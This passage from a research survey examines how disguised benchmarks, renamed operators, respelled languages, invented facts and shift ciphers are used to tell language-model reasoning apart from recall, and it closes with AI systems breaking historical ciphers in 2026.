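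Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop, which is only 11 problems, to the loss of meaningful names. But part of it could come from side effects of the disguise. The errors were malformed actions or actions the rules did not allow, and some may have been failures to copy a meaningless name. The researchers also limited answers to 2,048 tokens, which could have lowered scores more on the disguised versions if those needed longer reasoning.

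### Respelled languages in LINGOLY-TOO

In Blocksworld the prompt states the rules, but *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can work out rules for itself. It disguises 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad by respelling each language in up to six ways and removing its name, its language family and any geographical clues. Including the original versions, the benchmark has 6,995 sub-questions.

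Replacing letters at random would ruin many of the problems. For example, the Turkish ending that means "without" depends on the last vowel of the word. It is *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. So *ev* (house) becomes *evsiz*, and *tuz* (salt) becomes *tuzsuz*. The vowels in each pair are pronounced with similar lip and tongue positions, which makes the rule easier to notice.

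A valid respelling must therefore keep each vowel pair together. Suppose e and i become o and u, o and u become ö and ü, ö and ü become a and ı, and a and ı become e and i. If we leave the consonants unchanged for simplicity, *evsiz* becomes *ovsuz* and *tuzsuz* becomes *tüzsüz*. The rule still holds, but the words are no longer Turkish. Swapping only i and u would turn *evsiz* into *evsuz*, and the solver would have to learn an arbitrary link between e and u.

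Experts wrote a separate set of such constraints for each problem. They also preserved borrowed words that people might use as a starting point. In a problem about the language Taa, for example, many contestants had guessed that *bòkòsè* means "box".

The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems, where 1 means every answer is exactly right. On the respelled problems, GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 0.48, with 0.81 on the easiest level and about 0.31 on the hardest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 with extended reasoning and 0.30 without it, and o3-mini rose from 0.13 at low reasoning effort to 0.31 at high effort. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not show what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

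Khouja and colleagues checked in two ways that people could still solve the problems. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad examined a sample and confirmed that the same steps led to the answers. The team also randomly assigned 172 people to either the original or a respelled version of one of six fairly easy problems. Respelling lowered scores by 5.7 percentage points, which suggests that it makes the problems somewhat harder even for solvers who are unlikely to know the language.

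On those six problems, scores fell by an average of 8.6 points for all models and 5.8 points for reasoning models. The reasoning models lost about as much as people did, so the inconvenience of strange spelling could account for nearly all of their loss. The best score on the full benchmark fell by about 11 points, but nobody measured how much respelling would affect people on the harder problems.

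Other results indicate that knowledge of the languages helped on the originals. The drops were largest for widely spoken languages, at 0.59 for Japanese and Finnish problems and 0.57 for an Italian one. When the team removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original sub-questions but only 2% of the respelled ones. In one case it translated an English sentence into Welsh. Five problems the Olympiad had not yet published showed a similar drop, so memorised solutions cannot explain the whole effect.

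GPT-5's score fell to 0.29 when the team counted only its worst result across all versions of each question. They see this as evidence of brittle reasoning, but any inconsistent solver will have a low worst score over several attempts. A solver with an independent 80% chance of answering each of seven equally hard versions correctly would get all seven right only 21% of the time.

### The objection from tokens

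Respelling also changes how a model's input divides into tokens. A common Italian word may be a single token, while its respelled form may break into several fragments that the model has rarely seen together. This change may account for some of the drop in scores. The larger drops for widely spoken languages do not rule this out, because those languages tend to have both the most training data and the tokens that best fit their words.

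Khouja and colleagues tested the objection on Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model. They put dashes between letters or made every character a separate token, so that the original and respelled texts would split into tokens in the same way. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Spelling | Usual tokens | Dashes between letters | One token per character |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 8.7 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
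| Respelled | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Separating the letters did not improve the scores on respelled text, so the team concluded that poor tokens were not the main problem. But it also reduced the original version's advantage from 3.7 points to 0.6 with dashes and 1.8 with single characters. This may be because the model recognises words it knows by their usual tokens, which would make the effects of knowledge and tokens hard to separate. All six scores are also so low that small differences mean little. The experiment therefore weakens the objection about tokens but does not rule it out.

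### ZENT, BLIF and the Novel Operator Test

The comparison is cleaner when the disguised problem has a simpler structure. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) introduces the Novel Operator Test, in which operators combine true-or-false values. Each prompt defines an operator by listing its result for all four pairs of values. The model must then work out the result of a chain of one to ten operations.

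Four operators have their standard names: AND, OR, IF-THEN and XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Four others have invented names and less common definitions. BLIF means "A and not B", TARN means "neither", QUEX means "if B, then A", and DREM means "both the same".

The ninth operator, ZENT, has the same definition as XOR. A model that does well on XOR but badly on ZENT is failing because of the unfamiliar name. If it does well on both but badly on QUEX, the cause is QUEX's logic.

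In one two-step problem, A is true, B is false and C is true, and the model must evaluate (A BLIF B) BLIF C. The first step is "true and not false", which is true. The second is "true and not true", so the answer is false. A model that mistook BLIF for AND or XOR would also answer "false", and guessing is right half the time, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the model applied the rule correctly. Rao and colleagues used 50 problems for each operator and chain length.

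On chains of five operations, GPT-4o scored 99.5% with both the standard and the novel operators, but its answers averaged 141 tokens with the standard operators and 343 with the novel ones. Rao and colleagues take the longer answers as a sign that the model retrieves familiar operators and reasons explicitly about new ones.

The averages overstate the effect of familiarity because AND and OR chains are also easier to judge. A chain of ANDs is true only if every value is true, and a chain of ORs is true if any value is. GPT-4o answered both kinds with a single token, as the prompt had requested. XOR and ZENT make a fairer comparison because their logic is identical. GPT-4o used 187 tokens for XOR and 357 for ZENT, so the new name alone nearly doubled the length of the answer. Shorter answers were sometimes less accurate. On chains of two, GPT-4o answered every XOR problem with one token and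 scored 62%, while it wrote more for ZENT and scored 82%.

Llama 3.1 70B did struggle with the novel operators. The gap between its scores on the standard and novel groups grew from 11 points on chains of five to 28 points on chains of eight and nine. On chains of nine it scored 94% with the standard operators, 66% with the novel ones and 92% with ZENT, so the new names cannot explain much of the gap.

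Rao and colleagues attribute this gap to novel logic, but Llama's worst results also reflect answers given without written steps. It scored 40% on QUEX in chains of nine, and its wrong answers there averaged two tokens while its correct ones averaged 340. It could often apply the definition when it worked through the chain. QUEX is IF-THEN with the inputs reversed, so it is not wholly new.

Some of the errors may reflect confusion with familiar operators. On chains of two, all 14 of Claude Sonnet 4's wrong answers for DREM matched what a chain of ANDs would give. Rao and colleagues also report that errors on longer DREM chains match XOR, but this is weak evidence of confusion. DREM always gives the opposite of XOR, so a chain with an odd number of DREMs gives the opposite of the same chain with XORs. Since there are only two possible answers, every wrong answer on a chain of three or five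 must match XOR.

### Gaps caused by the output

Models write longer answers to disguised problems, so a tight token limit can create a false novelty gap. When Rao and colleagues first limited answers to 256 tokens, GPT-4o scored 98% on chains of five XOR operations but 44% when XOR was renamed ZENT. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the ZENT score rose to 100%, because the model no longer ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Across models, the shorter limit produced false gaps of 30 to 54 points.

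A second false gap appeared in Claude Sonnet 4's answers to chains of seven, where it scored 100% on XOR and 80% on ZENT. In all ten wrong ZENT answers, the model worked through every step correctly, reached "true", and then gave "false" as its final answer. It made the same kind of mistake on the familiar operator IF-THEN. The failure came after the reasoning steps, although the scores alone would suggest that the name ZENT had disrupted the reasoning itself.

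Both artefacts are easy to miss in a study that reports only accuracy. Researchers can detect them by recording how many answers reached the limit and by comparing the last written step with the final answer.

### Random strings and ordinary words

The choice of new names matters too. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) compared three kinds of name in 35 games whose rules were written in a formal language. Each model received a game's rules and five moves, and had to list all the facts about the resulting position. The table gives the percentage of positions that each model got exactly right.

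| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered terms (term1, term2) | Ordinary nouns (chair, forest) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 64.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Ordinary nouns hurt all four models' performance the most. The researchers suggest that the nouns' real meanings conflict with their roles in the game. Numbered terms have no such meanings but look alike, so a model may confuse them. Random strings are both meaningless and distinct.

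A second measure, which gives partial credit, supports the case for random strings. It divides the number of facts that appear in both the model's list and the correct list by the number that appear in either. If the correct position has ten facts and the model lists nine of them plus a false one, it scores 9/11, or 0.82. All four models scored higher with random strings than with either of the other two disguises. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher with random strings (0.898) than with the original names (0.865), although it got fewer positions exactly right with random strings.

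Świechowski and colleagues describe the overall loss as mild. That fits the Gemini models better than GPT-OSS 120B, which lost more than three quarters of its exact answers under every disguise. Even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap in exact answers between games with the original terms and games with numbered terms grew from 8.9 points after one move to 18.1 after ten.

Familiar names can also cause interference. The rules of a game called *farmers* accidentally left out two sensible restrictions on what a player can keep. With the original names, the models applied the missing restrictions anyway and got the position wrong, apparently because they followed their idea of how such a game should work instead of the rules.

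Models do not always do better with random strings. GPT-4 solved fewer Blocksworld problems with random names than with deceptive words. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) reports that ChatGPT reasoned less accurately about relations named with random strings of letters than about relations named "r1" or "r2", and attributes the difference to how the strings were split into tokens. Newer models may handle such strings better, but the studies also used different tasks, so they do not show which kind of name is easiest in general.

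### Real and invented facts

Another kind of disguise replaces facts. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia passages and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every passage, with new people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept the versions coherent. For example, if the original had nine injured and five dead, for a total of 14 casualties, the new numbers also had to add up.

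All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions, with overall accuracy falling by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. The largest drop on any one type of question was 15.7 points, for a small Olmo 3 model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% overall, so its error rate rose by more than three quarters.

Not all of this loss comes from reasoning. All nine models also did worse on questions whose answers had changed but were stated directly in the passage, and six of these drops were statistically significant. Even finding and copying a name or number seems to be harder when it is unfamiliar. On reasoning questions whose correct answer was the same in both versions, only three models had a significant drop.

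Tighidet and colleagues then checked how often the models' errors repeated the real-world answer. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of errors on reasoning questions did so. The researchers conclude that models do not usually recall a stored fact instead of reasoning.

The low rate shows that the old answers interfere little when the details are fully replaced, but it doesn't show that recall contributed nothing to the original scores. A model that recognises a passage about the Apollo programme may answer the original question correctly from memory. If the fictitious version names a different programme, with different people and dates, nothing prompts that memory, so the model's success or failure depends on something else.

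The altered riddles in Fascendini and colleagues' study did cause interference from memory, probably because they kept most of the familiar wording. MemoReason also shows a conflict when some familiar details remain, since passages that mixed real and invented facts were harder than wholly invented ones. As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half were fictitious, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced.

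### Rewriting the logic

*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) presents LogiQAte, a benchmark of 1,108 questions that changes more than names. The paper calls its method structure-preserving because the correct answer is supposed to stay the same. But the method deliberately changes how a problem expresses and combines its facts, so the solver often has more to do. In one example, "5 km north and then 3 km east" becomes a six-stage walk that ends in the same place.

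Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 fell from 98% to 56% on formal logic questions and from 64% to 44% on questions about directions when the questions were rewritten. Borah and colleagues conclude that models rely on surface patterns, and note that two human evaluators scored up to 99% on both versions. Those scores suggest that careful people can solve the rewritten questions, but they don't show that both versions take the same effort. As with longer additions, extra steps create more chances for error, even for a model that has memorised nothing.

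Some published examples also change the meaning. In one, "A is the brother of B" becomes "A is the sister-in-law's husband of B". But B's sister-in-law could be the sister of B's spouse, and her husband would not be B's brother. In another, "Humans are mammals" becomes a double negative that also implies that something exists that is not an animal. Human annotators checked the questions, and the team used a theorem prover to check the simplified logic premises before rewriting them. If other questions have similar flaws, some answers marked wrong may be reasonable.

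Recall even helps with one of the number puzzles, which replaces each number with its MD5 hash, a 32-character code designed to look random. Without running code, a model can realistically decode the hashes only if it has memorised those of common numbers. In one case, GPT-5 decoded a series of hashes correctly and worked out that the missing number was 31, but then answered 141, the number that would come after the end of the series.

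### Which disguises isolate recall

Distinct, meaningless names come closest to isolating recall, if they replace all the familiar ones and the model has enough room to answer. A control such as ZENT shows how much the name alone matters, and a human trial such as the one for LINGOLY-TOO gives some idea of how much difficulty unfamiliar text adds. None of these studies uses both controls.

Giving ordinary words new roles, or mixing real facts with invented ones, adds interference from what a model already knows. These methods are better suited to testing whether a model can set that knowledge aside, which is a useful ability but separate from reasoning. LogiQAte's rewritings can add reasoning steps, so the score gaps between its original and rewritten problems don't measure how much a model had relied on recall.

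Even the most careful rewording of a problem blocks only the memories that its original names and spelling would trigger. Once Gemini 3.1 Pro had recognised Blocksworld, it could use the well-known strategy of moving every block to the table and building the goal from there. A small novelty gap is therefore good evidence that a model does not need the familiar words, but the model may still be using a familiar method.

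## Ciphers as controlled experiments

Ciphers give researchers more control over familiarity than renamed problems do. Researchers can vary a cipher's rarity and difficulty separately and see how each affects accuracy.

### Three properties that vary separately

A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places forward in the alphabet, wrapping around from Z to A. To decode FDW with a shift of 3, the solver moves each letter back three places. F becomes C, D becomes A and W becomes T, which gives CAT. Cryptographers call a shift of k places rot-k, so this one is rot-3.

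The difficulty of a shift cipher depends on how far the solver has to count. Moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one, so rot-25 is as easy as rot-1 for anyone who notices this, and rot-13 takes the most counting. Rot-13 is also the most common shift on the web, because people in online forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. Rot-1 and rot-3 often appear in tutorials, rot-3 because Julius Caesar used it. In most subjects the common problems are also the easy ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of difficulty. Shift ciphers help separate them because the most common shift is also the hardest.

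The third property is the probability of the answer. The hidden text can be an ordinary sentence or nonsense while the decoding rule stays the same. A short program can generate any number of these problems and check the answers.

### Common shifts and likely sentences

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used shift ciphers to test whether language models do better on common tasks and likely answers, even when a rule fully determines the answer. They expected this because the models learn by predicting text. They counted how often each shift appears in C4, a large public collection of web text, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decode 100 ordinary sentences encoded with each of the 25 shifts. Every prompt gave the shift and a solved example.

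GPT-4 scored 82% on rot-1, 76% on rot-3 and about 50% on rot-13, the three most common shifts in C4. It scored below 3% on all the others. Difficulty cannot explain why it scored only 2% on rot-2, which lies between two shifts it handled well. When it failed, it often still produced fluent English. It correctly decoded a rot-13 sentence as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but decoded the same sentence in rot-12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

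GPT-4 did worst on rot-13 even though it is by far the most common of the three ciphers in C4, so frequency does not fully predict the ranking. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents from C4. The extra counting that rot-13 requires could also have lowered GPT-4's score.

They then kept the shift at 13 and varied how likely the sentences were. The likely sentences came from a news site. They made less likely ones by replacing some words with improbable words of the same length, and the least likely ones by also shuffling the word order. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the likely sentences to 13% on the least likely.

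Bayes' rule shows why the probability of the answer might matter:

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

The first term on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded text, and the second measures how likely it is as a piece of writing. A perfect decoder gives every wrong answer a fit of zero, so the second term makes no difference. With an imperfect decoder, it can change the answer. Suppose a model's decoding makes STAZ fit 10 times as well as STAY, but STAY is 1,000 times as likely to appear in text. The model should then prefer STAY by 100 to 1, even if the correct answer is STAZ. The researchers claim only that a system trained to predict text will tend to behave as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does it.

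The probability of the answer therefore confounds any cipher test that uses ordinary English, because a model may get some of its score by guessing what a half-decoded sentence should say.

Tokenisation is another possible confound, as it was with the respelled languages. McCoy and colleagues asked both models to spell 1,000 words that each form a single token, and both got more than 99% right. The models therefore know how common words are spelled, but coded text is harder to read. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that text encoded with a Caesar cipher takes 2.48 times as many GPT-4 tokens. Splitting text into more tokens may lower scores on ciphers in general, but it poorly explains the gap between rot-2 and rot-3, because both turn words into similar-looking nonsense.

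A related experiment compared Pig Latin with an invented variant. Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds *-ay*, so *long* becomes *onglay*. The variant, "Boar Etruscan", adds *-uv* instead, so *long* becomes *ongluv*. GPT-4 converted 39% of sentences correctly into Pig Latin and 13% into Boar Etruscan, although the two rules require the same steps.

### Twenty-five shifts and five levels of probability

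These experiments mostly had models answer without writing out steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, examined what changes when a model decodes one letter at a time. They built seven-letter strings by joining a three-letter token to a four-letter one, so that every answer had the same number of tokens. They used an older model, GPT-2, to estimate how likely each string was, and sorted the strings into five bins. The most likely bin held words such as "mariner" and "shrines", and the least likely held nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They encoded 100 strings from each bin with each of the 25 possible shifts, which gave 12,500 strings for GPT-4 to decode.

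The researchers compared four prompts. The standard prompt described the cipher and gave one solved example. The text prompt also showed the decoding of that example, with one line per letter. The math prompt had the model turn each letter into a number, subtract the shift and turn the result back into a letter, using a table supplied in the prompt. The number prompt removed the letters. If A is 0, FDW becomes 5, 3, 22, and subtracting 3 gives 2, 0, 19, which would stand for CAT.

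They set out four ways in which a model might decode, each of which should leave a recognisable pattern in the scores:

| Process | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Exact application of the rule | 100% at every shift |
| Application with occasional slips | Accuracy falls as the number of steps rises |
| Memorisation | A spike at the most common shift, 13 |
| Reliance on likely text | Higher accuracy on likely words |

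The second pattern follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model gets each one-place move right 99% of the time and always counts in the shorter direction. A seven-letter word in rot-4 needs 28 moves, so the model would decode it correctly about 75% of the time. In rot-12 the word needs 84 moves, and accuracy drops to 43%. Rot-13 needs 91 moves and should be the hardest, at 40%. If accuracy rises at rot-13 instead, counting cannot explain the rise.

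With the standard prompt, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. With the text prompt, it averaged 32%, and its scores showed all of the last three patterns. Accuracy fell as the shift grew towards 12, jumped at 13, and recovered at the highest shifts. GPT-4 also decoded likely words much more accurately than nonsense. On rot-13, it decoded 70% of the strings in the top bin and 26% of those in the bottom bin. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

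The recovery at high shifts suggests that GPT-4 sometimes counted in the shorter direction, and its mistakes support this. For shifts of 20 to 23, the wrong letters clustered where they would if the model had moved the right number of places in the wrong direction. A solver can decode rot-22, for example, by moving back 22 places or forward four, but GPT-4 sometimes moved back four.

Prabhakar and colleagues tested these patterns with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct answer while the others stay fixed. The factors were the probability of the coded text, the probability of the answer, the frequency of the shift in C4, the size of the shift (k), and the smaller of the forward and backward distances, min(k, 26 − k). All except the probability of the coded text had a significant effect (p < 10⁻¹⁵), but with thousands of problems, even a small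 effect can produce a p-value that low. The frequency measure is also less informative than it looks, because rot-13 is so much more common than the other shifts that the measure mostly separates 13 from the rest.

### Right answers after wrong steps

GPT-4's written steps provide more direct evidence. For two shifts, the researchers compared the letters in those steps with the final answer. Each row of the table gives the results for 100 strings.

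| Shift and type of answer | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rot-4, likely words | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Rot-4, nonsense | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Rot-13, likely words | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Rot-13, nonsense | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

GPT-4 got all the steps right for only 16 of the 100 likely words in rot-13, yet it gave the right answer for 70. It must have corrected many of its own errors, as a reader does with a misprint. The same tendency lowered its accuracy when the right answer was nonsense. In rot-4, the model decoded 21 nonsense strings correctly in its steps, then gave a different final answer for 14 of them.

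The bottom row is the best evidence for memorisation. A model cannot repair a nonsense string by guessing a likely word, yet GPT-4 recovered from wrong steps 19 times in rot-13, compared with only once in rot-4. Prabhakar and colleagues propose that when a shift is common, the model can also convert the coded text directly into the answer, which helps when its steps go wrong. The training data is unlikely to include coded versions of strings like "xcbrouw", so the model probably does this by a practised way of converting letters or short groups of letters, not by recalling stored words.

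The model still needed to write the letters down. When the researchers told it to work through the steps but write an asterisk in place of each letter, its accuracy fell to about the level of the standard prompt. Errors in the solved example mattered much less. GPT-4 did about as well when the example contained random letters, or when the description said rot-13 and the example used rot-14. It seems to have taken the layout from the example and the method from what it already knew about shift ciphers, knowledge it could not use in a test with an unfamiliar rule.

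### What the number version implies

GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the number version at every shift. This version requires the same arithmetic as the cipher, so the model's failures with letters did not come from an inability to subtract, wrap around at 26 or follow the instructions. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had the core abilities needed to decode the ciphers almost perfectly, so its chain of thought was not purely symbolic reasoning.

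The number and text prompts are not quite comparable because they require different amounts of written work. The number prompt has the model write out each subtraction, while the text prompt has it go from one letter to another in a single step. The math prompt is a fairer match for the number prompt because it includes the same subtractions and supplies the letters' positions. GPT-4 did better with the math prompt than with the text prompt, but it still scored lower than it did on numbers and still had a spike at 13. The remaining differences are the conversion of letters to numbers and back, and any influence of familiar letters and words on the answer.

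Handling letters is thus an auxiliary demand, so a low score on a letter cipher is weak evidence that a model cannot follow the rule. But the high score on numbers is not evidence that it can follow a new rule, because subtraction is among the most common procedures in any training data and the prompt supplied the formula.

### Which patterns survive in newer models

In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of the earlier tests to OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model. It was far more accurate on shift ciphers than the earlier models, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

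The effect of frequency was harder to see. When the answers were likely sentences, o1-preview did about equally well with rot-12 and rot-13, and a gap appeared only when the answers were less likely. It also used many more reasoning tokens on rot-12 than on rot-13, even where its accuracy was the same. Similarly, GPT-4o wrote longer answers for ZENT than for XOR.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found both effects in GPT-4o. They used 25 texts made of real words and 25 made of nonsense words, so each text counts for four percentage points in its set's score. The table shows the percentage of texts GPT-4o got exactly right when the prompt did not restrict the format of the answer.

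| Task | Words | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decoding | Real | 100 | 80 | 68 |
| Decoding | Nonsense | 28 | 40 | 32 |
| Encoding | Real | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoding | Nonsense | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The encoding results are especially informative because the correct output is always gibberish, so the model cannot improve its answer by choosing a likely word. GPT-4o also wrote no steps when it encoded. It scored 64% on real words with a shift of 3, but 4% on nonsense and zero at the other shifts. This pattern fits Musawi and Lu's explanation that it had memorised the coded forms of common words.

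Another prompt had the model write a table of all the letter substitutions before answering. GPT-4o's tables were almost always in a valid format, and all the valid ones were correct. Yet with a shift of 9, it got only 2% of the texts right. The tables serve as a comprehension check because they show that the model could state every substitution even when it failed to apply them to a text.

Musawi and Lu present the cipher as a benchmark on which contamination gives no advantage, because anyone can generate endless new texts. Their results contradict this for a shift of 3, where practice with that shift and remembered words seem to help even with new texts.

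Evidence about later reasoning models is thinner. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o4-mini on the Caesar cipher and on Atbash, a rarer cipher that swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. The smaller o4-mini did much better, particularly on Atbash. The two ciphers add almost the same number of tokens to a text, so fragmentation should affect them about equally. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which tests a way of generating better instructions for a model, reports the largest gains on the rarer shifts, possibly because the new instructions explain how to wrap around the end of the alphabet. If so, models do worse on rare shifts partly because they skip this step unless reminded.

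Of the three patterns, the advantage for likely answers has the best support in models newer than GPT-4. The frequency effect has weakened and appears mainly on harder items or in the length of the reasoning. Researchers have rarely tested the effect of the number of steps directly since 2024, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the full design, with every shift and several levels of probability, on the leading models of late 2026.

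### Misspelled answers in GardenBench

A test can make guessing less useful by making the right answer look wrong. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) does this with ten cipher problems, part of a larger benchmark that the team runs daily on commercial models. Each prompt states the rule, and the models cannot use tools. One rule, Atbash, numbers the letters from 0 to 25 and replaces x with 25 − x. Others multiply before adding, as in (ax + b) mod 26, or change the shift according to a letter's position in the word.

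Some of the hidden words contain a deliberate spelling mistake. Under the rule 25 − x, for example, BENCHMARK becomes YVMXSNZIP. If the test's designer swaps the H and M and encodes BENCMHARK, the code is YVMXNSZIP. A model that applies the rule to every letter will reproduce the mistake, while one that decodes a few letters and guesses the rest will probably answer BENCHMARK. Unlike a random error, that answer shows how the model went wrong.

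In the second half of August 2026, the 16 models averaged somewhere between 50% and 60% on the ciphers. That average includes some weak models. GPT-5.5 averaged 90% over the four text-only sets of problems, so it solved at least 60% of the ciphers even if it was perfect on the other three sets. The marking also counts a correct word as wrong if the model adds any explanation, which Anthropic's models often did, so the average partly reflects how well models followed the required format. It also combines misspelled and ordinary words, so it doesn't show how often models guessed. Separate scores for the two would directly measure how much models favour likely answers.

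### Working out the cipher from examples

GardenBench and the cipher category of KOR-Bench give the model the rule, but *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out. Its prompt shows three texts with their coded versions, and the model has to work out the method and decode a fourth. The benchmark encodes 262 short texts about subjects such as health records and bank accounts, each in nine ways, for a total of 2,358 problems.

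One text begins "Peter was born". In rot-13 this becomes "Crgre jnf obea", and a solver can find the shift by comparing P with C. WordShift, a cipher made up for the benchmark, gives "erPet was nbor". The letters stay the same, and the solver has to notice that the first three letters of each word have moved to the end.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 45.14% of the texts exactly right, followed by o1 with 40.59% and DeepSeek-R1 with 25.91%. GPT-4o scored below 9%. All these models are now old. Familiarity with a cipher helped Claude, which solved 83.21% of the rot-13 problems but only 39.12% of the WordShift ones. Familiarity doesn't explain every result, since o1 did better on Atbash (79.01%) than on rot-13 (59.92%) and solved only 14.89% of the texts that were written backwards.

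A cipher can also be new to one model and familiar to another. Li and colleagues based one of their custom ciphers on a puzzle that OpenAI had used to demonstrate o1. On that cipher, o1 scored 50.38% and Claude 4.96%. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length, came second with 24.05%, so long reasoning may explain much of o1's lead, but the choice of puzzle could also have favoured o1.

To separate finding the rule from applying it, Li and colleagues repeated the test and told the models which algorithm had produced the code. DeepSeek-R1's score rose by 31.81 percentage points, o1-mini's by 14.49 and Claude's by only 5.30. Identifying the cipher was therefore a large part of the problem for DeepSeek-R1. But naming an algorithm is not quite the same as stating a rule, because the name also lets a model recall what it has read about that algorithm. This adds prior knowledge while removing the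 need to discover the rule.

The models also guessed, sometimes replacing a word with a synonym that letter-by-letter decoding could not produce. Li and colleagues took the 40 most predictable texts and inserted noise to make them less predictable. Claude's accuracy fell from 59.17% to 25.08%, and o1-mini's from 24.25% to 5.83%. Guessing probably accounts for only part of the drop, because noisy text may also be harder to read and copy. Still, like the earlier experiments, this result shows that a score on natural text can greatly overestimate how reliably a model decodes.

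### Reversible and irreversible substitutions

A third kind of test doesn't require the model to decode anything. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) studies in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. A model given 20 film reviews labelled positive or negative may learn the task from them, or it may just recognise the task from pretraining. The researchers wanted to estimate how much of the model's success comes from learning.

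The experiment has two versions, both of which replace some of the tokens in the examples and in the test question. In the reversible version, each replacement is fixed, so if "today" stands for "love" once, it does so everywhere. A model could in principle discover this from the examples. In the irreversible version, the same tokens change, but each occurrence gets a new random replacement, so there is no consistent rule to discover. Any help from the unchanged words, or from recognising the task, should be about the same in both versions. The difference in accuracy therefore estimates what the model learned from the prompt.

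The researchers swapped only tokens of similar frequency, so that common words did not turn into rare ones. Where possible, they also chose examples that contained the test question's replaced tokens, to give the model a chance to learn them.

With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B classified 64.7% of Amazon product reviews correctly in the irreversible version and 72.3% in the reversible one. The gap grew from 4.7 percentage points with five examples to 10.1 with 50, as expected if the model was learning from the examples. Four small models, each tested on four tasks, scored higher on the reversible version in 13 of 16 comparisons. The gaps were close to zero on a task about what a pronoun refers to, where only 10% of the vocabulary changed. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, scored higher on both versions, but the gap between them was no larger.

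This is an unusually good control because it compares two equally strange texts and does not rely on an assurance that the task is new. But a performance gap between them does not prove that the model worked out the substitutions. If "today" keeps appearing in positive reviews, a model can learn to associate it with the positive label without connecting it to "love". Consistent replacement also preserves repetition within a text, which random replacement destroys. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that no method is likely to separate learning from retrieval perfectly, and give more weight to the gap's existence than to its size.

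### Historical ciphers solved in autumn 2026

In the experiments above, a model's knowledge of likely text makes it harder to measure how well the model follows a rule. But breaking a code without the key requires this knowledge, because the codebreaker must try many keys and recognise the one that produces sensible language.

AI systems became very good at breaking historical ciphers in the autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report, describes how Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter written on Napoleon's orders. The decoding took six hours, after the letter had gone unsolved for more than 200 years.

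*GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of how the model solved a message encrypted with Enigma, the cipher machine that German forces used in the Second World War. When asked to try a website's list of unbroken messages, GPT-6 Astra picked one that might be related to another on the list. It guessed that the text contained the place name "Rosenow" twice in a row. Such a guess, called a crib, lets codebreakers reject every machine setting that would not produce it. The model then wrote software to simulate an Enigma machine and search the settings, and it found the key.

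Historical knowledge also helped GPT-6 Astra decode a German radio message from the First World War. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) explains that the cipher arranges letters and digits in a grid according to a keyword, and that a list of known wartime keys is available. According to Tech Times UK's *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026), the model found a historical keyword that worked, then matched the decoded message to naval records from 1918.

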